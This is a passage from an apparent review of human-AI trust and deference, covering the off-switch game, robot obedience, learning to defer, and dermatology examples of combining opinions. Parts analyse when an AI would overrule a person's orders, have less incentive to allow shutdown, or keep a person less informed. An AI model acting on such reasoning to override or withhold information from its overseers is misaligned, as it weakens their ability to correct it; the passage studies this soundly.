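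A robot doing physical work with a person can use other cues. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla, 2020) describes a person and a robot taking apart an electric car battery. The person positions the battery and the robot loosens the screws. If she puts it the wrong way round, the robot may drive its screwdriver into one of the battery's modules. A robot with no model of the person must either trust her unconditionally, which is dangerous, or check everything she does, which is slow. Alhaji and colleagues suggest that it could watch whether she has met the conditions for the task, is paying attention and follows the safety rules. If its trust fell, it could move more slowly or with less force. They chose these cues partly because observing them should not add to her workload. The paper is a proposal and does not test whether the cues predict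 mistakes.

The signs that a person can be trusted also vary with the situation. Tielman and colleagues point out that speed matters more in some tasks and precision in others. The system cannot observe some actions, and sometimes it can only determine later whether a message was true.

In a dermatology clinic, incomplete records make it hard for the system to judge doctors, just as they make it hard for doctors to judge themselves, because missed melanomas come to light only if the patients return. A system that counted every untreated mole as a success would overrate a doctor who called nearly everything benign. If it left untreated moles out, it would overlook most of her missed melanomas.

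Pathology results provide a partial check on a person's competence at diagnosis, but Centeio Jorge and colleagues think no such check exists for trustworthiness in the wider sense, and they call this their main difficulty. Researchers who decide what human trustworthiness is, choose measures of it and then design a study around them risk confirming their own assumptions. The team compared its measures with people's ratings of their own trustworthiness, but people may rate themselves inaccurately.

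They therefore prefer to compare the results of the system's decisions and check whether a trust model does better than always trusting, never trusting or trusting at random. This is a sensible minimum, but good results can come from a poor model. If nearly everyone in an experiment is reliable, a system that always trusts will do well without learning anything about them. The test is more informative when people differ and some are unreliable at particular tasks.

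### Objections to machines that rate people

Some researchers hold that only humans can trust, and that developers should describe their systems in terms such as "expectation" and "reliability". Tielman and colleagues reply that the word "artificial" distinguishes "artificial trust" from human trust. The term refers to mechanisms that are inspired by human trust but need not follow psychological theories of it. In the models above, the fraction (*u* − *r*)/(*u* − ℓ) is calculated the same way whether it is called trust or expected reliability. The choice of word matters more when a system estimates honesty or benevolence, because people may then assume that it understands their motives.

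People's dislike of being rated is harder to address by defining terms. Alhaji and colleagues say they aim to allow for human errors, not to judge the person, but the same record could serve either purpose. For example, a hospital that stores each doctor's error rate to determine when its software should ask for a second opinion could also use the figures to decide whom to promote. Tielman and colleagues add that people on a team should ideally know that a system keeps a model of them, but that a system that tells someone "I don't trust you" could damage the working relationship. They report very little research on how a system should explain its assessment of a person to that person.

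Because systems might wrongly overrule people, Tielman and colleagues proposed that a system err towards trusting the person in morally sensitive situations. In their view, the person might in turn err towards trusting the system too little. They also report a common agreement that a person must always be able to stop the system, even when stress or anxiety may have impaired that person's judgement. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) similarly proposes varying the autonomy of robots in dangerous environments so that people keep responsibility for decisions that require value judgements.

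An AI system has good reason to treat a doctor's decision about whether to operate on a frail patient of ninety-two differently from her judgment of whether a mole is malignant. It can check her judgment of the mole against a pathology report, but no report can show whether the operation was the right choice. The system therefore can't estimate her reliability on such decisions from a record of right and wrong answers, and a low estimate would mostly reflect that she weighs things differently from its designers.

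Erring towards trust has a drawback when the person is mistaken about a fact. Tielman and colleagues cite work on "disobedient AI", which argues that refusing an instruction can be in a person's best interest, for instance when she lacks some information.

### When waiting for permission pays

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. They imagined a robot considering an action whose value to a person, *U*, may be positive or negative. The person knows *U* and the robot does not, but the robot's goal is to do what is best for her. It can act at once and obtain *U*, switch itself off and obtain 0, or tell her what it intends and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

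A rational person will allow the action only if *U* is positive, so waiting yields *U* when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. Without her answer, the robot can only choose whichever of acting and switching off is better on average. The gain from waiting is therefore

gain = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids the losses from bad actions. Compared with switching off, it keeps the benefits of good ones. The gain is the smaller of these two amounts, so it is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

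Suppose a clinic's system can cancel follow-up appointments that seem unnecessary. It estimates a 70 percent chance that a cancellation is worth +10, because the slot will go to someone who needs it, and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −10. Cancelling at once has an expected value of 7 − 3, or 4. Asking a doctor who knows the right answer has an expected value of 7, because she stops the bad cancellations. Asking adds 3 because there is a 30 percent chance that it avoids a loss of 10.

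This result depends on her decision carrying information about *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options, so the robot would have no reason to keep its off switch.

### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool by himself, which should not offer him an off switch. A simplified version of the game shows how good a person's judgement has to be for the system to trust it.

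Let the action be worth +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The system's chance of being right is *q*, which is at least one half. The person judges correctly with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. If the system acts at once, its expected value is

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

If it defers, a good action goes ahead with probability *p* and a bad one with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected value is

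*qp* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 1.

The second value minus the first is *p* − *q*, so deferring is better exactly when *p* exceeds *q*. In that case deferring is also better than switching off, because *p* + *q* is greater than 1.

| | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Defer to a person with *p* = 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Defer to a person with *p* = 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

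An AI system should defer to a person who is right 80 percent of the time if the system is 60 percent likely to be right, but not if it is 90 percent likely. Both probabilities have to be about the case at hand, because the comparison will go wrong on hard cases if either one is an average. The comparison also assumes that the system must either follow the person or ignore her, but combining the two opinions can give better results.

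The calculation shows why overconfidence is dangerous in a system that can decide whether to ask. Suppose the system puts *q* at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6, and the person's *p* is 0.8. It will act at once, expecting 0.80, but will get 0.20, half of what it would have got by deferring. System C, described earlier, is 90 percent confident about moles that it gets right only 62 percent of the time. If it compared its 90 percent with a doctor's 80 percent, it would overrule her on the moles where her judgment would help most. Underestimating *p* would cause the same mistake. A developer who tests only whether the system estimates people's reliability accurately would miss errors in the system's estimate of its own reliability.

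The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a wrong action does five times as much harm as a right one does good, a system with *q* = 0.9 should defer to anyone whose *p* is above about 0.64. This supports having a system defer readily when its mistakes could do serious harm. But if asking reduces the benefit by *k*, deferring in the original version is worthwhile only when *p* − *q* is greater than *k*.

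Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic kind of mistake. In their model, the person is most likely to be wrong when little is at stake and seldom wrong when a lot is. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

gain = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π′ is how fast the person's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and a correction is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise concludes from this analysis that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what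 she wants and knows she is irrational.

Designers can make a system too unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less valuable to the person, and this loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Whether to obey orders

The off-switch game does not specify how the robot learns what the person wants. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns this from the person's orders, some of which are mistakes. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. She knows how much she cares about each feature of the outcome, but the robot has to infer it.

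A robot with a correct model of the person provably does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. It does strictly better unless she is perfectly rational, in which case the best policy is to obey every order. The advantage comes entirely from disobedience. As the robot learns her preferences, it follows fewer of her orders, until it carries out only those that are best for her. The worse her orders are, the more it can eventually gain by ignoring some of them, although it learns more slowly because bad orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

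The argument for disobedience weakens if the robot's model is wrong. Suppose the appointment system has learned from a doctor's orders that she cares about medical risk and waiting times, but it does not know which patients are too frightened to ring back after a cancellation. When she orders it to keep such a patient's appointment, the system takes the order for a mistake and cancels anyway. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out features the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than one that always obeyed. When designers are unsure which features matter to people, it is therefore safer to include extra ones than to risk leaving out any that matter.

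How far a robot trusts a person also depends on how it infers her preferences from her orders. The theoretically best robot combines her orders with its prior beliefs about what people want, while a simpler one picks the preferences that make her orders most likely. The simpler robot obeys her first order whenever any preferences would make that order the best one. Under one model of human error, its behavior also stays the same if it is wrong about how error-prone she is. This is a considerable advantage because a person's trustworthiness is hard to measure.

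Milli and colleagues use the simpler robot's obedience to detect a faulty model. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one it checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever received. A robot with a sound model should almost always find that it would have. If it often finds that it would not have, its model of the person's preferences is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when the model was missing features and did not worsen them in the long run when it was not. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

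### When the person lacks information

A person can have excellent judgement and still decide badly because she has not seen what the system has seen. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has obtained a piece of code, and only the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy type, made for version 1.0, or the modern type, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

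| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user cannot tell which kind of code it has. She should refuse on version 1.0, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and agree on version 2.0, because the average of −1 and +5 is positive. The average payoff over the four combinations of code and version is then (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the average rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. So the best policy sometimes has the AI act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational and the AI shares her interests.

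Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer to her without loss, and that if the AI knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving her more information does not reliably make the AI defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI did best by always asking when she knew only the first digit of her version number, and by running one kind of code without asking when she knew the full number. The average payoff rose from 1 to 1.33 because, with her better information, they could avoid the crash and run the code in every other case, provided the AI sometimes acted alone.

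Telling the person what the system has seen is a more promising remedy if the system can share everything relevant. If the AI in the first example could say which kind of code it had, the user would know both facts and could approve only the two good combinations. The average payoff would rise to (3 + 5)/4, or 2, and the AI could ask every time. A limited message is less dependable, since Garber and colleagues show that letting the AI send a little more information can sometimes make it defer less. They also considered a person who does not consider why the AI is consulting her. Giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, so an AI that sought the best result might have a reason to keep her less informed.

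The analysis so far covers a single decision with a rational person whom the AI can consult without penalty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of situations, and in each one the AI either acts by itself or asks for oversight. The AI asks because of the rewards it has learned, not because it has built-in uncertainty about what the person wants. A designer using this approach would have to make sure the rewards favour asking when the person's judgement is better.

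## Rules for deciding whose judgement to follow

A clinic that has good estimates of how reliable the dermatologist and the AI system are still needs a rule for using those estimates to make a decision. For example, the dermatologist might put the probability that a mole is malignant at 0.7, while the system puts the probability that it is benign at 0.8. The dermatologist could weigh the two opinions herself, the system could do so before it shows her anything, or a separate program could calculate the answer from both.

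### Following whoever is more likely to be right

The simplest rule is to follow whoever is more likely to be right about this mole. Here the system is more likely to be right, so the patient goes home. A person can apply this rule without calculation, much as Lee and Moray's plant operators did. Errors in the two numbers matter only if they change which is larger.

The drawback is that the rule ignores one opinion. The decision would be the same whether the dermatologist was 51 percent or 79 percent sure of cancer. The rule also leaves the system's confidence in "benign" at 0.8, although a competent doctor's disagreement should make everyone less sure of that diagnosis.

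### Combining the two opinions

Bayes' rule uses both opinions, and the calculation is easiest with odds. The odds of malignancy are the probability that the mole is malignant divided by the probability that it is benign. The dermatologist's odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the system's are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the two diagnoses were equally likely before anyone looked, and the opinions rest on independent evidence, the combined odds are the product:

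2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58.

This is a probability of 0.58/1.58, or about 0.37. "Independent" means that, among moles with the same true diagnosis, knowing one party's opinion doesn't help predict the other's.

With two diagnoses and an even prior, the combined opinion always favours the more confident party's diagnosis, but with less confidence than that party if the two disagree. With three diagnoses, it can favour one that neither party put first. Suppose the dermatologist assigns probabilities of 0.50 to melanoma, 0.45 to a harmless mole and 0.05 to a wart, while the system assigns 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. Multiplying the two probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling the products to add up to one gives a harmless mole a probability of about 0.80.

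Without the even prior, the result depends heavily on whether the two opinions already include the base rate. Suppose one in ten of the moles that the clinic examines is malignant. If both opinions already allow for this, multiplying their odds counts the base rate twice, so the clinic has to divide the product by the prior odds of 1/9. The combined odds become 5.25, a probability of 0.84. The system's "benign" is mild evidence of cancer in this case, because its 20 percent is twice the base rate. If both parties instead judged the mole as if the two diagnoses were equally common, as a classifier may do if its developer trained it on equal numbers of each, the clinic should multiply the product by 1/9, which gives a probability of about 0.06.

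Few doctors would do this arithmetic for each patient, so it suits a separate program that receives both opinions. The program also has to put the two opinions on the same scale. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) combines human and machine classifications in a model that allows for the different ways people and algorithms express confidence. For example, a clinic could use past pathology results to work out how often the dermatologist is right when she writes "fairly sure", and how often the system is right when it gives 0.8.

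### Adding the costs

At 0.37, the mole is more likely benign than malignant, but the patient may still need a biopsy. Suppose that missing a cancer is ten times as bad as doing a needless biopsy. If *p* is the probability of malignancy, a biopsy has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and leaving the mole alone has an expected cost of 10*p*. The biopsy is better when

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 0.09. With a probability of 0.37, leaving the mole has an expected cost of 3.7 and the biopsy 0.63, so the dermatologist should do the biopsy even though the system was the more confident of the two.

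The system's estimate supports the same decision even though its label differs from the dermatologist's, because its 20 percent chance of malignancy is also above 9 percent. A screen that showed only the word "benign" would hide this agreement. With the dermatologist's estimate of malignancy at 0.7, the system would have to be about 96 percent sure that the mole was benign before leaving it became the better choice.

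The threshold depends on a judgement about harm. If a missed cancer and a needless biopsy were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5 and the patient would go home. A program can apply the threshold, but people have to decide how harmful each error is.

### Inaccurate confidence and shared errors

Suppose the system states a 0.98 probability of "benign" for moles like this one, but is right about only 80 percent of them. From the stated figure, the program would calculate a combined probability of malignancy of about 0.05 and leave the mole alone. The correct figure is still 0.37. Following whichever party is more likely to be right would give the same answer with either figure, because the system is ahead at both 0.98 and 0.80. Rules that make fuller use of the probabilities need them to be more accurate, so a developer should calibrate the system before anyone combines its opinion with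 a doctor's.

Shared errors do the most damage when the parties agree. Suppose the dermatologist and the system both think there is an 80 percent chance that another mole is benign. If their evidence is independent, the chance of malignancy falls from 20 percent to about 6 percent, and the patient can go home. But if both judged the same blurred photograph in the same way, the second opinion adds nothing. The chance is still 20 percent, and the patient should have a biopsy. Most real cases will fall between these two. The same problem arises when a dermatologist looks at the system's answer before forming her own, because she may then agree partly because she has seen it.

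### When a team can do better than either member

Shared errors also limit how much a team can gain. In the table, the dermatologist classifies 70 of 100 moles correctly and the system classifies 80 correctly, whether or not their errors overlap.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Only the system right | 24 | 15 |
| Only the dermatologist right | 14 | 5 |
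| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |

If the clinic always followed the system, it would get 80 cases right. If it could tell who was right in every disagreement, it would get 94 right with independent errors but only 85 with overlapping ones. The dermatologist is right in 37 percent of disagreements when errors are independent and 25 percent when they overlap, so overlapping errors are a reason to side more strongly with the more accurate party.

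Complementarity, in which the team does better than either member alone, therefore requires the two to make different mistakes. It also requires some sign of who is right. Suppose the clinic follows the dermatologist in a share *a* of the disagreements in which she is right and a share *b* of those in which she is wrong. With independent errors, the number of correct diagnoses is

80 + 14*a* − 24*b*,

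so the team beats the system only if *a* is more than about 1.7 times *b*. With overlapping errors, *a* has to be more than three times *b*. Confidence can provide the sign if each party tends to be surer when it is right. A large gap in accuracy makes the condition harder to meet. If the system were right about 99 moles in 100, the dermatologist could correct at most one error, and she would have 99 chances to introduce a new one.

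Many studies use the easier test of whether people do better with AI than without it. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that anyone can pass this test by always following a system that is more accurate than they are. Passing it therefore doesn't show that the person is needed, though there may be ethical or legal reasons to involve her.

### What experiments have found

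*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied the stricter test to 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

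| Experiments | Combination compared with the better party alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with open-ended responses | 0.19 |

The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

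In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The average therefore mostly reflects how well people decide for themselves when to follow the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at making that decision. They cite one research team's experiments, which used the same interface and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each task. On bird photographs, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which is less than the 73 percent they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

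The same pattern could arise even if people were equally good at telling when to trust the AI in both situations, because whether favouring one's own answer helps or hurts the team depends on who is more accurate. Imagine a person who keeps her answer in 90 percent of the disagreements in which she is right and 60 percent of those in which she is wrong. Suppose their errors are independent, as in the earlier table, and the system is right about 80 moles and she is right about 70. The team then gets about 78 right, which is worse than the system alone. If their accuracies are reversed, the team gets about 83 right, which is better than either alone.

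The baseline is also slightly inflated. Researchers identify the better party after seeing the scores, while a clinic has to choose without knowing which is better. When two parties are about equally good, the one with the higher score was probably luckier.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI in October 2026. AI agents found and screened the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier one. The pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Without eight outlying experiments, the second figure was −0.20. Results were better when the people and the AI divided the work, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

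The stricter comparison could use only 171 of the 1,955 results because most experiments never measured the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents on only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably provides little evidence about the newest models.

People in these experiments may have done badly because they had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants were given the right answers. When people received both explanations and the right answers, the person and AI together tended to do better than the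 better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, though the true value could be zero or below). With explanations only, they did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31).

None of those experiments compared people who received the right answers with people who did not, so something else may explain the difference. Vinas and colleagues tested physicians who saw the outcome after every patient and still believed false labels. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback can obstruct learning, and recovery from a disease is a noisy signal. They also say, citing Steyvers and his co-authors, that using a formula to combine independent human and AI judgements reliably beats either party alone. This suggests that the averages are disappointing more because people were asked to apply the rule themselves than because a second opinion has little value.

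### Training a system to hand cases over

The AI system can also apply the rule itself. In this approach, which researchers call learning to defer, a developer trains the system to choose which cases to decide and which to hand to a person. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, credit Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with pioneering it.

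Let *r* be 1 when the system hands over a case and 0 when it decides the case itself. Let ℓ be the cost of an answer, so that a right answer costs 0, and let *c* be the cost of the person's time. In a basic version, training tries to minimise the average over all cases of

(1 − *r*) × ℓ(system's answer) + *r* × [ℓ(person's answer) + *c*].

This loss counts the person's errors in full, so handing over a case that she will get wrong does not reduce it. If every error adds 1 to the loss, the best policy is to hand over a case when the person's chance of being right exceeds the system's by more than *c*. The simplified off-switch game led to the same comparison.

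The policy can differ a good deal from handing over every case the system is unsure about. In the example below, the first rule hands over a case when the system's chance of being right is below 75 percent, and the second uses the loss above with *c* = 0.05.

| Kind of mole | System right | Dermatologist right | Confidence threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the trunk | 95% | 90% | System decides | System decides |
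| Under a fingernail | 60% | 80% | Hands over | Hands over |
| On scarred skin | 65% | 60% | Hands over | System decides |
| On the face | 80% | 90% | System decides | Hands over |

Referring moles on scarred skin to the dermatologist would waste her time, because she is worse at judging them than the system is. The system is fairly reliable at judging moles on the face, but she is better.

Training the two parts together also lets the system specialise in the cases it keeps. Once it has learned to hand over fingernail moles, for example, its own mistakes on them no longer count. Training on a plain count of errors is difficult, because a small change to the system usually leaves the count the same. Mozannar and Sontag worked on consistent estimators for this problem, which are substitute losses that lead to the best policy given enough data.

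It is hard to get enough data to estimate a person's accuracy, because the developer needs the person's answers, without AI help, on cases with known diagnoses. Estimating one dermatologist's accuracy on one kind of mole to within five percentage points takes about 250 such moles if the accuracy is around 80 percent. Few clinics have that many fingernail cases, for example, for each doctor. A developer can pool the doctors' answers instead, but the system will then decide which cases to hand over using the doctors' average accuracy, which may differ from that of the doctor on duty.

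People's skills also change after the system is trained. A dermatologist may improve at fingernail moles because she now sees many, or get worse at trunk moles because she rarely sees them. The system's policy stays the same until someone retrains it on new answers. If the dermatologist leaves, the system may be poor at the cases it used to give her, because nothing in its training rewarded it for learning them.

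The value of her time is also hard to express as one number, because an extra case matters little on a quiet morning and much more when forty patients are waiting. If the clinic can review 100 of every 1,000 moles, *c* should be high enough that the system hands over only the 100 on which she adds most, and it should change when staffing does. Finally, the system either decides a case itself or hands it over entirely, so the clinic loses the benefit of combining two opinions unless the system also passes on its own estimate.

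### Estimating one person's chance of being right

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, found a way to estimate a person's accuracy from only 20 answers. They tested it by having lay people use someone's age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. In a small preliminary study, participants' stated confidence had no significant relation to their accuracy, so the researchers looked for an estimate that did not rely on it.

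Each participant first made 20 predictions without AI. A program fitted a set of if-then rules to those answers, and the participant corrected any rule that did not match how they had decided. For each new case, the program then found the ten most similar cases with known answers and checked how often the participant's rules got them right. The estimate was

(1/10) × Σ [*wᵢ* × *sᵢ* + (1 − *wᵢ*) × 0.5],

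where *sᵢ* is 1 if the rules are right about similar case *i* and 0 if they are wrong. The weight *wᵢ* is 2/(2 + *dᵢ*), where *dᵢ* measures how different the two cases are, so distant cases pull the estimate towards a coin toss. If the rules are right about eight of the ten and every distance is 0.5, each weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.74. The program would favour the participant over an AI that was 70 percent confident.

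In a test with 30 people, this method picked the right party in 76.4 percent of the cases where only the person or only the AI was right. A rule of following the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70 percent did so in 66.7 percent. The main experiment had 293 complete submissions, and 289 were valid. The AI was right in 14 of the 20 test cases, or 70 percent.

| What participants saw | Final accuracy |
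|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's advice and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The advice and both parties' estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| The advice at once if the AI was likelier to be right, otherwise only after answering | 76.7% |
| An explanation in every case, with the advice only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

The designs differ in who applies the rule. When participants saw both estimates, they had to compare the numbers themselves, and about a quarter said they ignored them. In the last two designs, the program compared the estimates and changed what participants saw or when they saw it, but the participants still made the final decision. Only the design that changed the order was clearly better than showing the AI's confidence (*p* = 0.027). The other two differences could more easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.078 for each).

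Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong advice. Ma and colleagues found no significant change in how often participants accepted correct advice, perhaps because people without AI already answered correctly in 80 percent of the cases the AI got right. These figures imply that the AI, a typical unaided participant or both were right in about 86 percent of cases, well above the best design's 76.7 percent.

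This method would be difficult to use in the dermatology clinic. A person can say that she expects married managers to earn more, but a dermatologist may not be able to write down how she recognises a melanoma, and the researchers doubt that editable rules suit images. The program also assumed that participants' methods stayed the same during the test, which was reasonable for 20 cases without feedback but would not be for a year of practice. If the program underestimates a doctor, it may steer her towards wrong advice that she would otherwise have rejected.

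### Agreeing in some cases and complementing in others

All these rules treat the quality of the AI's advice on each mole as a separate matter. Amin and colleagues argue that the cases affect each other through trust. In their model, a person who feels confident enough keeps her own answer. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with a probability equal to the share of her confident cases on which it agrees with her. So advice that can't change her confident answers still affects how often she follows the AI when she is unsure.

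An AI model that advises a dermatologist can complement her judgement or align with it, and these two aims conflict. A complementary model is designed to be right where she is unsure, but it may contradict her so often elsewhere that she stops listening to it. An aligned model matches her judgement where she is confident, so she trusts it, but it gives her little help where she is unsure. Suppose she is confident about 60 of 100 moles and judges 90 percent of those correctly. Without help, she judges 60 percent of the other 40 correctly.

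| AI design | Agrees with her when she is confident | Right when she is unsure | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 95% | 62% | 78.8% |
| Complementary model | 60% | 85% | 84.0% |
| One compromise model | 85% | 78% | 84.1% |
| Both specialists | 95% | 85% | 87.5% |

With the complementary model, for example, she follows the advice on 60 percent of the moles she is unsure about, so she gets 75 percent of them right (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 60).

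A single model struggles both to align with people's judgement where they are confident and to be accurate where they are unsure, because the best settings for one task can be wrong for the other. In one simulation by Amin and colleagues, an admissions committee is confident about applicants whose test scores best predict success and unsure about others whose grades are the better guide. A simple model has to use the same weights for scores and grades for every applicant. Amin and colleagues prove that the trade-off gets steeper as such a model approaches perfect alignment, because further changes barely improve alignment but keep reducing accuracy on the cases where people are unsure.

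Their solution is an ensemble of the two specialists. A routing program compares how confident each specialist is about a case and shows the person the advice of the more confident one. The person still decides whether to take that advice. The program doesn't use the person's own confidence, which would be hard to measure in practice.

Amin and colleagues tested the ensemble on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. The researchers simulated people's answers and confidence from 4,644 labels that people had given to 500 images, instead of having live participants work with the AI. They assumed that the simulated people followed the trust model. On their own, the simulated people were right 65.1 percent of the time.

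| AI design | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The ensemble produced the most accurate team, but it was 7.5 points more accurate alone than with the simulated person. By the test that Vaccaro and her co-authors used, this is a loss, and the clinic would do better to let the ensemble decide. The complementary model and the model trained for team accuracy pass that test, although their teams were less accurate than the ensemble's. The researchers stopped training each model at about human accuracy, to leave room for a human contribution. Their proof covers simple models, and a larger model that could distinguish between the kinds of case might learn both jobs.

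The assumption about trust also needs testing. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, describes research in which people used AI advice more when it complemented their own expertise, though they did not always trust the adviser more. Gor and colleagues studied trivia players, who seemed to respond mainly to an AI teammate's recent accuracy. If doctors do the same, they could come to trust a system because it is accurate, and whether it agrees with them would matter less.

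Copying a doctor's confident judgements is also riskier in a clinic than in the theoretical model. The theoretical model assumes that nothing could have changed her mind, so repeating her mistakes does no harm. But a dermatologist who is confident that a melanoma is benign might look again if the system labelled it malignant. If an aligned system labels it benign because it has learned to copy her, she may take this as a second opinion and become more confident, even though the label adds no evidence about the mole.

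## How to measure whether reliance was appropriate

A clinic that adopts one of these rules will want to know whether its dermatologists rely on the AI system when they should. Neither asking them how much they trust the system nor counting how often they agree with it would show this.

### Questionnaires and agreement rates

Self-reported reliance is only a rough measure of actual reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their reports explained only 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it.

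Even a better trust questionnaire would not measure whether reliance was appropriate, because trust makes people follow bad advice as well as good. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI system's help. Participants who trusted the system more accepted more of its correct advice, but also more of its wrong advice.

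Agreement rates have a similar fault. In their study of logic questions, He and colleagues recorded two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Neither depends on whether the system was right. If the system is right in half of the disagreements, a dermatologist who adopts all of its right answers and none of its wrong ones has the same switch fraction as one who does the opposite.

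Many researchers therefore count every decision that matches wrong AI advice as overreliance and every decision that departs from correct advice as underreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this approach in 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Schemmer and colleagues object that it cannot distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. If a dermatologist mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole and the AI then gives the same wrong diagnosis, this measure records overreliance, even though the advice changed nothing.

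### Answering twice

The remedy is to find out what the person thought before she saw the advice. In the judge-advisor design, which comes from research on advice between people, the "judge" answers, sees the advisor's answer, and then answers again. Twenty of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used such a sequence.

Schemmer and colleagues use the first answer to define two ratios. They leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whom she relied on in those. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which she was first wrong and the AI was right:

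Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI's right answer, out of all cases in which her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.

Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which she was first right and the AI was wrong:

RSR = cases in which she keeps her right answer / all cases in which she was first right and the AI was wrong.

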